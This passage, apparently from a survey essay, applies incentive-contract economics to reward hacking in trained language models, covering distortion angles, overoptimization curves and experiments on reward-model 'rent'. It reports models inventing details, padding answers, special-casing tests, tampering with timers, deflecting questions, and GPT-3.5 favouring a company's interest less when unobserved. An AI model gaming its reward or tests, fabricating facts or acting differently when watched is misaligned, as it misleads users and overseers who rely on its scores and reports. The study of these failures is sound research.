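### Does "inevitable" follow?

The proof assumes, beyond the axioms, that the evaluation measures some dimensions and ignores the rest completely. The axiom requires only that the evaluation report fewer numbers than there are dimensions. An evaluation that reports the single number $\sum_i w_iq_i$, which adds up all the qualities at their true value, satisfies the axiom, but an agent that maximizes this number divides its effort ideally, whatever $\lambda$ is. So the agent neglects qualities because the evaluation omits or misweights them, not because the evaluation is finite.

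Wang and Huang could reply, probably correctly, that no real rater reports the true total. But that is an empirical claim about raters, so the size of the error matters more than its existence. The next section covers how closely a measure has to point in the direction of true value.

A similar theorem by Skalse and others, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, has the same limitation. A reward is unhackable if no change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. When the possible policies form a continuous range, a reward is unhackable only if it is trivial, such as a constant, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. For a finite set of policies, however, an imperfect but unhackable reward always exists, apart from a degenerate case. Language models have continuous parameters, so the first result is more relevant to them. It proves that a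 harmful change of policy exists, but not that training would make it.

The conclusion also depends on $\lambda$ being above zero, which Wang and Huang assume. They also assume that the agent values the unmeasured qualities in the same proportions as the principal, but a policy that learned from human text might be far more polite than its users want. The shortfall is relative to the ideal use of the same budget. If developers let the policy in the table use ten times as much computation, completeness would still get only 3% of the new budget, but that is almost as much effort as it got in the ideal division of the old one. An unmeasured quality can therefore improve a great deal while remaining "neglected" in the theorem's sense.

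Wang and Huang present their result as a unified explanation of flattery, padding and the exploitation of badly specified goals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, is more cautious. It treats neglect of unmeasured qualities as one mechanism of reward hacking, distinct from exploiting a learned reward model, exploiting visible tests and tampering with the environment in which the tests run. A fixed budget of effort explains neglect well, but a policy that alters the timer in a speed test has found a new action that the model doesn't include. (Wang and Huang do conjecture that capable agents will eventually degrade the evaluation itself.)

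### More tools, less coverage

Under the fifth axiom, an agent with $T$ tools has at least $T+\alpha T(T-1)/2$ quality dimensions, where $\alpha$ is now the share of tool pairs that interact. For example, using a search engine well is one dimension, and passing its results correctly to a spreadsheet is another. If a fifth of the pairs interact, 100 tools create at least 1,090 dimensions, and 1,000 tools at least 100,900. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would reach at most 46% of them with 100 tools and 5% with 1,000. Coverage falls toward zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang think spending will normally grow more slowly than that, because connecting a new tool costs about the same each time, while checking it against all the existing tools costs more as their number grows.

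The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every interaction needs its own check. A test of the final result can cover many interactions at once. If an agent books a trip with ten tools, the traveler will notice any failed handoff that leaves her without a hotel room. Wang and Huang object that a single score carries only one dimension of information, but the earlier example of $\sum_i w_iq_i$ shows that one dimension can be enough to direct effort if it is the right one. Their objection is more convincing for defects that don't affect the visible result, such as a tool leaking the traveler's passport number.

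Wang and Huang then claim that distortion grows as coverage falls, but the main theorem they cite does not prove this. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable dimensions, again with $\lambda=0.5$ and $g_i(e)=\sqrt e$, and the evaluation gives each measured one a weight of 3. If it measures ten dimensions, the principal loses 18% of the ideal value. If it measures one, she loses 4%, and if it measures none, she loses nothing, because the agent then weights all the dimensions in the right proportions. The last case is Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage. More tools may well make reward hacking worse, but how much depends on the strength of the reward as well as on coverage. Wang and Huang suggest testing the claim by increasing the number of tools given to the same model and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out.

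### Qualities that rise together

Careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so effort on a measured quality may also improve an unmeasured one. Wang and Huang accept this but argue that the shortfall from the ideal persists unless the correlation is perfect. A trainer also needs to know whether the unmeasured quality will be better or worse than in the starting policy.

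For a policy trained with a KL penalty, $\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the answer follows from the formula. As the incentive strength $1/\beta$ increases, the average of any quality $q$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,E[q]}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathrm{Cov}(q,r),$$

where the covariance is across the answers that the policy currently gives. Suppose the reward is a program's test score, and test scores and readability are normally distributed in the starting policy with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Each point of improvement in the average test score then brings $\rho$ points of readability. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, each unit of measured effort brought $-\gamma$ units of unmeasured effort, so $\rho$ corresponds to $-\gamma$. If the better programs in the starting policy also tend to be the more readable ones, training on tests should at first improve readability without measuring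 it.

A positive correlation between the measured and unmeasured qualities of answers is the strongest reason to doubt that an incomplete reward must do harm, and a trainer can check for it by having people rate a few hundred answers from the starting policy. The benefit depends on the size of the correlation. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained to answer questions about charts received a reward only for the format of its answers. The reward rose 4.7-fold, but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. The correlation can also change during training, because the formula uses the covariance among current answers. Readable programs may pass more tests at the start, but once nearly every answer passes most of the tests, the remaining gains may come from special cases written to satisfy particular tests, which make the code harder to read.

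## How hard should an imperfect measure be optimized?

A principal with an imperfect measure has to decide how steeply the reward should rise with it. In 1994 the accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie worked out the best slope for an agent with several tasks, and the economist George Baker later gave the result a simple geometric form. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a performance measure by its risk and its distortion, which he measures as an angle.

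### The angle between measure and value

Suppose a unit of action $i$ adds $f_i$ to the principal's value and $g_i$ to the performance measure. If the agent chooses the actions $a=(a_1,a_2,\dots)$, the value is $f\cdot a=f_1a_1+f_2a_2+\dots$ and the measure is $g\cdot a$. Effort costs the agent $\tfrac12|a|^2$, half the sum of the squared actions. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, works through the case of a risk-neutral agent who earns a salary plus $b$ for each point on the measure. This agent raises each action until its marginal cost equals what it pays, so $a_i=bg_i$. The strength $b$ therefore determines how much the agent does, and the measure alone determines the mix. The total gain is

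$$b\,(f\cdot g)-\tfrac12b^2|g|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best strength,

$$b^*=\frac{f\cdot g}{|g|^2}=\frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$. At this strength the gain is $\tfrac12|f|^2\cos^2\theta$. If the principal could pay for value directly, the agent would choose $a=f$ and the gain would be $\tfrac12|f|^2$. The best attainable share of the first-best is therefore $\cos^2\theta$.

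For example, suppose the first action is fixing a program and the second is writing special cases that satisfy particular tests. Only fixing has value, so $f=(1,0)$, but the tests respond more to special cases, with $g=(1,\sqrt3)$. The angle between $f$ and $g$ is 60 degrees, and the first-best gain is 0.5. At the best strength, 0.25, the agent puts 0.25 into fixing and 0.43 into special cases. The value is 0.25 and the effort cost is 0.125, so the gain is 0.125, or 25% of the first-best. At twice that strength, the value doubles but the cost quadruples, and the gain is zero. At three times the best strength, the loss is 75% of the first-best gain.

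Doubling the best strength reduces the gain to zero at any angle below 90 degrees. A principal who mistook the measure for a perfect one would choose $|f|/|g|$, which is $1/\cos\theta$ times the best strength. Her share of the gain from a perfect measure would then be $2\cos\theta-1$, which is negative beyond 60 degrees, so she would do better to ignore the measure.

| Angle | Best share of the first-best | Share if she treats the measure as perfect |
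|---|---|---|
| 30° | 75% | 73% |
| 45° | 50% | 41% |
| 60° | 25% | 0% |
| 75° | 7% | −48% |

The angle depends on the agent's costs as well as on the measure. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* extends the index to more general costs and emphasizes that the original version depends on its context. If special cases cost the agent nine times as much as before, it writes far fewer of them, and the attainable share in the example rises from 25% to 75% with the same tests. Making a shortcut harder can therefore help as much as improving the measure.

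### Noise and distortion

Averaging reduces noise but not distortion, as the comparison of training rewards with wages showed. For a risk-averse agent, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, derive the best strength when a measure has both faults:

$$b^*=\frac{f\cdot g}{|g|^2+r\sigma^2},$$

where $r$ and $\sigma^2$ are again risk aversion and the variance of the noise. The attainable share of the first-best then becomes

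$$\cos^2\theta\;\times\;\frac{|g|^2}{|g|^2+r\sigma^2}.$$

If the angle is 60 degrees and $r\sigma^2$ equals $|g|^2$, the share is 12.5%. Averaging 100 independent readings raises it to 24.8%, and no number of readings can raise it above 25%. With an equally noisy measure that had no distortion, the share would be 50% with one reading and 99% with 100.

Rescaling the measure fixes neither fault. If the principal multiplies every reading by ten, the best incentive strength falls to a tenth of its previous value and the agent behaves exactly as before. Likewise, a trainer who multiplies both the scores and the KL penalty by ten gets the same policy.

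In RLHF, noise can become distortion when a reward model is fitted to a limited number of judgments, because the model learns some of the raters' random errors. Once the reward model is fixed, it makes the same mistakes every time it scores the same answer, and the policy can learn to exploit them. Collecting more judgments before fitting reduces this distortion, but it doesn't correct a preference that the raters share, such as a liking for confident answers.

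A measure can also correlate strongly with the true value and still create bad incentives. Gibbons gives Baker's example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price. The two may correlate strongly because the business cycle moves both, but paying managers for earnings would still encourage them to neglect the long run.

Prompt difficulty is the counterpart of the business cycle in training, because easy prompts get both good answers and high scores. Suppose difficulty contributes a variance of 3 to both score and quality, and differences between answers to the same prompt contribute 1 to each. If score and quality have a correlation of only 0.2 among answers to the same prompt, their correlation across all answers is still 0.8. The update compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is 0.2.

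### When the agent can recognize a loophole

In 1992, the retailer Sears stopped paying commissions to the mechanics in its auto-repair shops. The commissions had depended on the profit from repairs that customers authorized, and some mechanics had talked customers into unnecessary repairs. A mechanic knows which cars need work, but neither the customer nor the firm can easily tell.

Baker published a model of this problem in the same year. In it, the agent learns something about the situation before it acts, so it knows when effort will raise the measure without raising the value. Suppose that in three situations out of four, a unit of effort adds 1 to both the measure and the value. In the fourth, a loophole lets a unit of effort add 3 to the measure and nothing to the value.

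If the agent can't tell the situations apart, it works equally hard in all of them. At the best strength, 0.5, the principal and agent obtain 75% of what would be possible if effort went only where it had value. An agent that can recognize the loophole works three times as hard there as elsewhere. The best strength is then 0.25, and the share falls to 25%. If the principal keeps the strength at 0.5, the gain is zero.

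A policy can come to behave like the informed agent because training can reinforce different behavior on different prompts. If the tests for one family of programming tasks are weak, training on those tasks favors programs that special-case the tests, while training on the other tasks still favors sound programs. A trainer who optimizes harder because most of the tests are reliable also optimizes harder on the weak ones.

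Gaming of this kind is hard to observe, since the agent has reason to hide it. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied it in job-training centers that received awards for their trainees' results and had some choice over when to report them. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) tested whether strategic reporting was only an accounting trick or took resources away from training, and found that it harmed the organization's true goal. In *A General Test of Gaming*, they found that the correlation between a measure and the true goal fell after the organization began to reward the measure, as expected if agents were gaming it.

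Some problems with these measures did not come from gaming. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith point out that encouraging trainees to continue their education may lower their earnings in the short run and raise them later, so a short-term earnings target can penalize good advice. *The Performance of Performance Standards* reports that the short-run measures were weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to long-run benefits. It also found that cream skimming, the practice of choosing trainees who would do well anyway, had only small effects on efficiency, though it had been critics' main worry.

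In 2003, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for Chicago classrooms with implausible jumps in test scores and suspicious patterns of identical answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and concluded that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

### Incentive strength in training

A developer can strengthen the incentive by lowering the KL penalty or running more training steps. Best-of-$n$ selection applies the incentive without any training. A model writes $n$ answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. All three methods move the answers further from those of the starting policy, and the KL divergence measures this distance on a common scale. For best-of-$n$ with continuous scores, the divergence is $\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and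 3.6 for 100.

Close to the starting policy, the correlation between score and true quality plays the role of $\cos\theta$. If both are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, training on the score until the policy is a KL distance $K$ from the start raises quality by $\rho\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, compared with $\sqrt{2K}$ for training on quality itself.

In this normal case, quality never falls, however strong the optimization. The contract model's loss at high strength came from the agent's cost of effort, which a trainer doesn't bear. So if quality falls during training, the relation between score and quality must have shifted as the policy changed.

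This can happen even when the score looks excellent at the start, as an invented example shows. Let 999 in every 1,000 answers have a score equal to their quality, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining answer exploits the rater, scoring 6 with a quality of −5. The correlation between score and quality is 0.94. About three times in four, a check of 300 starting answers would contain no exploit and would show perfect agreement between score and quality.

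| Answers per prompt ($n$) | Chance that the program picks an exploit | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0 | −2.0 |

Researchers call this pattern, in which the score keeps rising while quality peaks and then falls, reward-model overoptimization.

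### Overoptimization curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured such curves in 2022. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" quality. They used its judgments to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the smaller ones. With $d$ for the square root of the KL distance, the following curves fitted the change in true quality:

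$$d\,(A-B\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(A-B\ln d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, like the gain in the contract model. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak in true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance but did not measurably improve true quality, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might depend on their settings. Because one model stood in for human judgment, the curves reflect errors in fitting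 the reward model but not mistakes that human raters share.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains the pattern much as the invented example does. Early in training, high scores correlate with real quality, but strong optimization moves the policy toward kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable. The paper also suggests that the problem worsens as models become more capable. Gao and colleagues' results give this only limited support. Their larger policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at about the same distance. They compared only two sizes, both small by current standards, so the question remains open.

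In a 2025 paper, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan based a definition of reward hacking on the change in correlation. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward among the starting policy's answers. Reward hacking happens when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. They recommend replacing the KL penalty with one based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, the average of $(\pi/\pi_0-1)^2$ over the starting policy's answers.

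The case for the change is easiest to see when the policy gives a single answer. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their starting averages, and call the proxy $\tilde r$. The best policy under a $\chi^2$ penalty is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\big(1+c\,\tilde r(y)\big),$$

where $c$ is the incentive strength. The average proxy reward rises by $c$ and the average true reward by exactly $\rho c$, whatever the shape of the errors, provided that $c$ is small enough to keep every probability from falling below zero. Under a KL penalty, probabilities rise exponentially with the score, which favors extreme scores more. At a strength of one third, an answer six standard deviations above the average becomes three times as likely relative to an average answer under the $\chi^2$ penalty, and about 7.4 times as likely under the KL penalty. In four test settings, including RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues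 found that their penalty limited reward hacking better than the KL penalty did.

In 2024, Thomas Kwa and others identified a more serious weakness of the KL penalty. If a score's errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are not extremely rare, a policy's average score can rise without limit while the policy stays close to its starting point and gains no quality. For example, suppose an answer with a starting probability of one in a million scores 10,000. Raising its probability to 1% moves the policy a KL distance of only 0.08 but raises the average score by 100. Capping the scores removes this particular danger.

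### Weaker optimization or a better measure

Choosing the right strength of optimization avoids losses, but the principal still can't get more than $\cos^2\theta$ of the first-best. At 30 degrees the strength hardly matters, since a principal who trusts the measure completely gets 73% of the first-best instead of 75%. At 75 degrees the right strength prevents a large loss, but gains at most 7% of the first-best. Weak optimization is therefore right when the measure is badly distorted and no better one is available at the scale of training. It also makes sense when the starting policy is already good enough to leave little to gain, or when a rare exploit would do serious harm.

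If a better measure is practical to obtain, it usually helps more than further tuning. Reducing the angle from 60 to 45 degrees doubles the attainable share. The better measure can be a combination of several measures. Budde (2007), *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, calculates the best weights for any set of measures and shows that a well-chosen set can reach the first-best if the agent is neutral to risk.

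Suppose that an answer's correctness and clarity are equally valuable and its length has no value. One score rewards correctness and length equally, and another rewards clarity and penalizes length by the same amount. Each score is at a 60-degree angle to the value, so either alone could achieve 25% of the possible gain. Their sum rewards only correctness and clarity, so together they could achieve 100%. If both scores rewarded length, the best combination would achieve only 33%. A trainer should therefore look for a second score whose errors are in the opposite direction from those of the first.

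Firms seem to do something similar. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, a 2004 study of car dealership managers' contracts, reports that firms tied the main bonus to the best available measure and appeared to use other measures to balance the manager's attention.

With any measure, the trainer has to find the peak of the quality curve, and she can't locate it from the score. She can save copies of the policy at several optimization strengths and have careful judges assess a sample of answers from each. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two copies takes roughly 800 answers from each. She should sample more heavily where she suspects exploits, because a sample of 800 could easily miss an exploit that appears once in 1,000 answers.

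The choice of agent also affects how strong the incentive can be. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, argues that a firm should hire managers who care more than it does about the results it measures poorly. It can then reward the well-measured results strongly, because the managers' preferences will keep them working on the rest. By the same reasoning, a trainer who plans to reward passing tests strongly could begin with a policy that puts more weight on readable code than she ultimately wants. The bonus doesn't change the managers' preferences, however, whereas training can make a policy lose its readable style, as noted earlier.

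## Do trained language models follow what the reward pays for?

Under the multitask and distortion models, an agent supplies whatever raises the measure, including things the principal has no use for. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction on language models in October 2026, in the experiment that produced the earlier figures on padding and invented facts. They built policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from three openly published model families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo. They also built reward models from the same families and trained them all on one set of comparisons, with each family contributing a third of the answers.

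After training on 20,000 comparisons, the Qwen reward model picked the better of two new answers 87% of the time, against 80% for Llama and 79% for OLMo. For the reinforcement learning runs, the researchers used a Qwen reward model trained on only 3,000 comparisons, so that its accuracy would match the Llama reward model's 79.8%. Differences between the resulting policies should therefore reflect the kind of mistakes each reward model makes rather than the number.

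The researchers used the average score of two stronger reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, as a proxy for true quality. As a check, two models from a fourth family, Gemma, compared pairs of answers directly and agreed with this average on about 86% of pairs. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and measures before each experiment and logged later changes.

### Rent and the capture index

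Wang and colleagues measure the reward model's score $s$ and true quality $q$ in standard deviations on a common set of answers. They define the rent of an answer as $s-q$, the part of the score that true quality doesn't back. The name comes from rent-seeking, economists' term for effort spent on winning a payment without producing anything in return. It is a different quantity from the rent that a worker with limited liability earns. The capture index is the share of a gain in score that is rent:

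$$1-\frac{\Delta q}{\Delta s}.$$

If training raises the score by 2 and true quality by 1.2, the index is 0.4. An index above 1 would mean that true quality fell.

After 600 training steps, the index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies. Depending on the policy, 41% to 66% of the gain in score was therefore rent. Wang and colleagues think the Llama policies did worse because their weaker starting point left less real quality to gain, although a weaker policy could also have more room for improvement.

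The rest of the gain was a real improvement in quality. In the most closely studied pairing, a Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model, the Gemma judges preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's about two thirds of the time. True quality then leveled off. In the first run, it peaked at step 370 and stayed flat while the score kept rising, so nearly all of the later gain in score was rent.

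True quality never ended more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak in any pairing. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty and conclude that rent under a normal penalty is mostly a transfer, with little loss of welfare. Since the trainer loses nothing when scores are high, such a transfer would be harmless as long as she didn't mistake the score for quality. But their average covers ordinary prompts, which rarely include questions about things that don't exist, and the policies changed a great deal on those questions.

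### What each reward model favored

The table shows how the policies handled the questions about invented studies, laws and towns, and 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Reward model | Capture index | Invented details | Factual questions unanswered | Factual questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
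| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The Qwen reward model favored confident detail. On the starting policies' answers, it scored invented specifics 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above an honest admission of uncertainty. The Llama reward model favored displays of diligence, such as advising the user on how to look up an answer instead of giving it. Wang and colleagues call the extra score for such a feature its price, and conclude that rent follows prices.

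The Llama reward model also scored invented details above honest uncertainty, by 0.56, on the Llama starting policy's answers. But training the policy on that reward model's scores cut its inventions from 95% to 30%, probably because a third kind of answer, the deflection, scored higher than either. A trainer who compares the rewards for only two behaviors can therefore predict the wrong result.

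Every trained policy answered fewer factual questions correctly than it had before training. The multitask model allows for this kind of loss in unmeasured work. The Qwen policy trained against the Llama reward model was at least selective, answering only a third of the questions but getting about 64% of those right, compared with 46% before. It still gave only about half as many correct answers as before training.

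By contrast, training did not make sycophancy, here meaning that a model adopts a wrong answer the user has suggested, more common. This was despite a rent of 0.37 to 1.37 standard deviations, which arose because only the stronger reward models marked such answers down. Before training, a wrong suggestion raised the share of wrong answers by 57 percentage points in the Qwen policy and 64 in the Llama policy, and training changed these figures by at most 9 points. This agrees with the covariance formula given earlier, under which training should not change a quality unrelated to the score.

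To find out where the rest of the rent came from, the researchers wrote eight rules that each remove one feature from an answer, such as its formatting or closing summary, and leave the other words alone, then scored the edited answers. Removing headings, bullet points and similar formatting eliminated 35% of the rent in the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, but at most 4% in policies trained against the Llama reward model. In the Llama-trained policies, lists of outside resources accounted for about 5%.

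The Qwen policy learned to exploit formatting during training. Removing the formatting increased the rent at step 100 and reduced it only later. Best-of-$n$ selection, which can only choose among the starting policy's answers, showed no rent from formatting.

The rules barely change answer length, so the researchers studied it by comparing the answers that three runs of the same pairing gave to the same prompt at the same step. Doubling the length of a Llama policy's answer raised the Llama reward model's score by about 0.10 standard deviations and lowered true quality by about 0.05. Extra length slightly improved the Qwen policies' answers, so the researchers suspect that Llama policies add padding while Qwen policies add useful detail. Length accounted for 14% to 30% of the rent, depending on the pairing.

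Results from larger models give some indirect support. When developers trained Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, on preferences, the share of answers with formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points respectively. It then stayed flat in the last stage of training, where the reward came from automatic checks.

### Reward models from the policy's own family

Economists have long debated whether regulators who come from the industry they oversee favor it, or understand it better and are harder to fool. A similar question arises when a developer builds the reward model and the policy from the same pretrained model.

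Reward models gave answers from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more rent than reward models from other families did. This advantage was present before any optimization and barely changed when a program picked the best of 256 answers. Under reinforcement learning, at a KL distance of 4, the capture index differed between same-family and cross-family pairings by 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.10, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

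One reason to expect this is that the update rule compares a policy's answers with one another, so a bonus given to all of them cancels out, like the ten points added to every score in the earlier example. Favoritism would matter more if a developer used the reward model to choose between policies from different families.

### How well the contract models predicted this

The two reward models were equally accurate, and both correlated with true quality at about 0.71, but they led to opposite faults. In the geometry of distortion, they were at about the same angle to true value but pointed in different directions. To predict what the agent will do instead of the intended work, a principal needs to know both the angle and the direction.

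The correlation also gives a numerical prediction. In the normal case described in the previous section, optimizing the score raises true quality by $\rho$ times as much, so the capture index should be $1-\rho$ however strong the optimization is. With $\rho=0.71$, that is 0.29. Best-of-$n$ selection came close, with an index of 0.24 to 0.37 across the four pairings at a KL distance of 4. (The match is rough, because the correlation among answers to the same prompt may differ from 0.71.)

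The reinforcement learning results did not match this prediction. In the first run of the Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. By the end, the policies were at KL distances of 112 to 261, far beyond the roughly 4.5 that choosing the best of 256 answers can reach. At such distances the relation between score and quality had evidently changed, a risk described in the previous section.

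A better measure reduced distortion, as the theory predicts. The average capture index under best-of-64 selection was 0.42 when the reward models learned from 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 with 20,000, and 0.17 with 80,000. These differences are much larger than any effect of family.

Two remedies suggested by the theory did less well. One was to train the policy on the lower of the Qwen and Llama reward models' scores. This cut the capture index from 0.41 to 0.22, but the Gemma judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's in only 61% of comparisons, down from 67% with one reward model. The answers also grew to 728 tokens. Both reward models favored length, so combining them couldn't correct that error.

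The other remedy was a deduction for length. The researchers had chosen its size in short trial runs so that answers would stay near their original length, but over a full run it shortened them from 224 tokens to 152, and the judges' preference fell to 60%. The evidence is thin, with only two runs of each remedy, but it suggests that correcting a known distortion is harder than just subtracting the right amount.

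The experiment leaves other predictions largely untested. Apart from three short exploratory checks with other KL penalties, it used a single incentive strength, so it can't show which strength is best. No pairing showed the steep decline in true quality that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts for unlimited optimization. The rewriting rules explained only 6% to 30% of the rent, and rules and length together explained at most about half. Nobody has yet shown where the rest came from. Larger policies might also find ways to raise the score that models of this size cannot.

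The stand-in for true quality is itself flawed. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatically chosen rewards, trained policies with the same two 8-billion-parameter reward models. On a set of school mathematics problems, a Qwen policy's accuracy fell from 32% to zero under each. The automatic check found no valid answers because the policy had started using the format required by a different set of problems, on which its results improved. The reward models had overlooked an explicit instruction, and scores with this kind of error would count as true quality in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

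This probably doesn't overturn their main result. When they trained a policy directly on the stand-in, the Gemma judges preferred its answers 76% of the time, so the stand-in was a better guide than the small reward models. (The researchers also tried using it for occasional checks, and frequent mild checks worked better than rare severe ones.) But the judges are language models too, and if people and all these models share a preference, perhaps for confident prose, the capture index would miss it.

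### Describing a contract in a prompt

Some researchers study incentives by describing a contract or a conflict of interest to a language model and recording what it does. They don't train the model, and the payment is only a number in the text. These experiments test whether a model can interpret an incentive and tends to act on it. The policies that Wang and colleagues trained received no description of the reward, and their behavior changed only through training updates.

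Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as a shopping assistant that serves a customer but also represents an oil company. The customer preferred an electric car, and the store offered a Tesla and a combustion-engine Porsche. GPT-4 chose the Porsche in nearly every trial. GPT-3.5 chose it in 62% to 77% of trials when the prompt said that the company would see its explanation, and hardly ever when the company would not see it.

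GPT-3.5's response resembles hidden action, since it served the company less when the company couldn't watch. But neither model was rewarded for either choice, and the researchers described the company's values in a few sentences of the prompt as a substitute for training. They studied conflicts between a finished model and its users, so the principal was the customer rather than a trainer. They also acknowledge that their design doesn't separate hidden action from hidden information.

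*Contracting for LLM Delegation* includes a small experiment with an actual contract. The prompt offered a language model a share of the proceeds from solving mathematics problems and told it to maximize its profit. The model chose between a cheap and an expensive solver, set a token budget, and could see the results of its last 20 decisions. All three models tested in this role chose the expensive solver more often as their share rose, as the theory predicts. They also used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable. Because the prompt supplied the goal of maximizing profit, the experiment doesn't show whether training would give models that goal.

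Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, varied the incentive more finely. A model can take a sure reward of 0.35, or give it up and pay a cost $k$ to learn which of a partner's options is unsafe. The warning makes the team succeed. Success is worth 1 in total, and the model receives a share $\alpha$ of it. Helping therefore pays the model only if

$$\alpha>0.35+k.$$

With $k=0.10$, the model should help if its share is above 45%. At a share of 30% it would lose by helping, although the team would gain 0.55.

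GPT-5.6 Sol switched choices almost exactly where the formula predicts, with an average error of 0.013 in the share over nine values of $k$. The open-weight model Nemotron-3 Ultra also came close, with an error of 0.024. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff. It had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and it sometimes mentioned the partner's safety in its written reasons. A model can understand a contract without following its incentives, and the incentive constraint would then predict its behavior badly.

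In another part of the study, Malenfant used an automatic method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score well. This is closer to training because it selects on the score, but the model's parameters still don't change. The score fell whenever a model paid for information. Before the rewriting, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 paid for it in 51% of cases, and its team succeeded in 22% of games. With the rewritten prompts, the model almost never paid and the team always succeeded.

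The rewritten prompts relied on a regularity in the game. The unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so each player could avoid it without a warning. When Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of the visible values, the rewritten prompts succeeded in 12.5% of games and the original prompt in 89%.

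## What happens when the measure is an evaluator's opinion?

Economists call a performance measure a subjective evaluation when it is someone's opinion and no third party can check it. A court can enforce a commission based on sales, because the sales figure is the same whoever looks it up, but it cannot establish whether a manager honestly thought an employee's work was good. RLHF relies on subjective evaluations, because whether an answer is helpful, clear or tactful is partly a matter of opinion.

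### Why an opinion is hard to pay for

Suppose a firm promises a worker a bonus of 60 if his boss thinks he has done well. Once he finishes the work, the firm can save 60 by reporting a low opinion, and a worker who expects this has no reason to make an effort. The firm could remove this temptation by spending 60 whatever the boss reports. But after a bad report the money would have to go to a third party, since a worker who received it either way would have no incentive. According to Lang (2023), Malcomson noticed this in 1984 and Carmichael in 1989.

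*Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) also took the worker's own opinion into account. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited* (Chen, Chen and Ho, 2016) worked through the case with two possible opinions, good and bad. The boss and the worker each form a private opinion of the work, then both report. Suppose that, when the worker makes the intended effort, their opinions combine as follows.

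| | Worker thinks the work is good | Worker thinks it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Boss thinks the work is good | 60% | 10% |
| Boss thinks it is bad | 10% | 20% |

In a contract of MacLeod's kind, the boss pays the worker 60 if she reports "good" and nothing if she reports "bad". If she reports "bad" and the worker reports "good", she must pay 70 that nobody receives, which economists call burning money. A boss who thinks the work is good expects the worker to agree six times in seven, so a false report of "bad" would cost her 60 on average, as much as the bonus. A boss who thinks the work is bad expects a dispute only one time in three, so an honest report costs her about 23 on average, less than the bonus. The worker has no reason to lie, because his report doesn't affect his own pay.

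Honest disagreement of this kind happens one time in ten, so the contract burns 7 on average, on top of average bonuses of 42. If the two disagreed twice as often, the penalty would have to be 84 and the average loss would be 16.8. The loss also grows with the bonus, because a larger bonus gives the boss more to save by lying. This helps explain MacLeod's finding that the best contract varies pay less than one based on a measure that a court could verify.

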